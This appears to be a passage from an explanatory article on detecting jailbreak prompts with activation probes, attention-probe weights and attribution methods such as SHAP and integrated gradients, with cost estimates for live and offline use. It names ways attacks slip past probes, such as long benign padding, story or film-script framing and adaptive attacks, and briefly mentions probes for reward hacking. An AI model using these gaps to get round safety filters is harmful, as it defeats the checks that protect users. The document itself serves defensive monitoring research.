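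The averaged probe misses nearly all attacks in long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. Suppose the request's 20 consecutive tokens each score 5 and the other 980 tokens each score −1. The average is −0.88, so the prompt looks harmless. The selected probe instead averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest result, which would be 5 here.

All three probes missed more than 40% of the requests rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. A probe that recognises most known jailbreaks can therefore still miss many requests framed as film scripts. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

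Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. A cascade can therefore use a probe for the clear cases, passing prompts that score below a lower threshold and flagging those above an upper one, and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Kramár and colleagues also found that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

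These figures come from deliberately difficult test sets rather than live traffic, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's refusal rates. The combined error also weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 10 times as heavily as a missed attack, and a service that chose different weights might prefer a different probe.

### Attention probes don't read the model's attention

The name "attention probe" is misleading in a discussion of attention maps. Such a probe reads activations and learns its own attention weights. With one head, its score for a prompt is

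score = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*v* · *y*ⱼ), where *w*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *y*ₖ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation of token *j* after a small neural network has processed it. Training on labelled prompts sets the query *q* and the value vector *v*. The weights *w*ⱼ show how much each token counts towards the probe's output, not which tokens Gemini attended to when it generated its reply. The probe doesn't need stored attention maps, and it could work on a hybrid model or one without attention.

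A reviewer could still colour the prompt by these weights to see which positions led to an alarm. This would explain only the probe, much as SHAP values explain only the classifier they are computed for. As in an attention map, a large weight at one position may also reflect words elsewhere in the prompt.

The probe's softmax also helps explain why the probe missed 87.88% of attacks in long prompts. If one harmful token has an exponential of 150 and every other token has 1, the harmful token's weight is 150/1,149 = 0.13 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00015 in a prompt of a million. The selected probe computes the weights within each 10-token window, where the same token would get 150/159 = 0.94.

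### Whether services use attention maps or attribution to block prompts

Cunningham et al. and Kramár et al. describe live systems that consist of probes and language-model classifiers. These systems don't use attention maps, integrated gradients or SHAP values to block prompts. Cunningham et al. also describe OpenAI's filters, in which a fast classifier checks whether content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content that does. Other providers may use unpublished methods.

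Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also uses activation probes, which Goodfire presents as efficient enough for real-time detection at scale. The probes are meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its training reward. The work is therefore not evidence about jailbreak detection, but it shows that interest in low-compute probes extends beyond filtering harmful requests.

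The compute they require could be enough to keep integrated gradients and Shapley values out of live filters. Running integrated gradients only on the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates would still add 0.055 × 100 = 5.5 readings per prompt on average. A classifier a quarter of the protected model's size would add about 0.014 in the same role.

The final row of attention weights takes little computation, so computation isn't a good reason to reject it. But probes also take little computation, and they work with fast attention code and learn directly from examples of harm. Attention-based detectors transferred better than Kawasaki and Lee's last-layer classifier, but that test used prompt injections. To find out whether attention helps detect jailbreak attempts, a service could add the final row to its existing probe and measure the change in detection rate at the same false positive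 rate.

### Offline uses

Slow methods are more practical after a service has made its decision. Anthropic's system would refuse 500 exchanges out of a million. Computing integrated gradients for each of those 500 would take 500 × 100 = 50,000 readings, or 5% of the number needed to read all the prompts once. Analysing a small sample would take far fewer.

Toolkits make feature attribution easier to run. *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a notebook for IBM's ICX360 toolkit, scores the words, phrases or sentences of a prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It uses Token Highlighter's scoring step but doesn't alter the prompt. In a GCG example, a piece of the gibberish string had the highest of the 23 word scores, 10.2, and "harm", a word from the request itself, had the lowest, 2.0. In a role-play example, the sentence with the request scored 0.32, and the two sentences that set up the role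 scored 0.21 and 0.18.

The notebook therefore highlights the disguise in one prompt and the request in the other. Both are useful places to start reading, but neither shows why the model might comply. The notebook doesn't print Qwen's replies, so it isn't clear whether either prompt worked. The scores also depend on how the software combines tokens. "Provide" scored 4.6 in the word-level analysis and 1.6 in the phrase-level one, which used a different setting, so an analyst should compare scores only within one run.

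Attribution can also help developers debug a text classifier. Suppose a filter flags harmless requests for film scripts. A developer could estimate Shapley values for the filter's score on several of these prompts and look for words that keep raising it. If "script" stands out, the developer can replace it with "essay" and run the filter again. If the score falls, the developer can add harmless prompts about scripts to the training data and check that the filter still catches attacks. The analysis doesn't need access to the chat model, and it takes little compute. Running a filter with 70 million parameters 500 times on a full prompt would take about as much compute as having a model with 8 billion parameters read the prompt four times.

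Reviewing a successful jailbreak requires the version of the chat model that gave the answer. The service has to keep the full prompt, including the system prompt and template markers, and be able to load the old weights if it has since updated the model. The reviewer can then delete the passages that attribution picks out to test their effect, or draw an attribution graph if the incident is serious enough.

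A customer of a closed service can run a simpler version of this test through the API. For a prompt of 12 sentences, the customer could remove one sentence at a time, request 10 replies to each version and count the refusals. With 10 replies to the original prompt for comparison, this takes 130 requests. The simpler test would miss sentences that matter only in combination, and 10 replies per version would reveal only large changes in the refusal rate.
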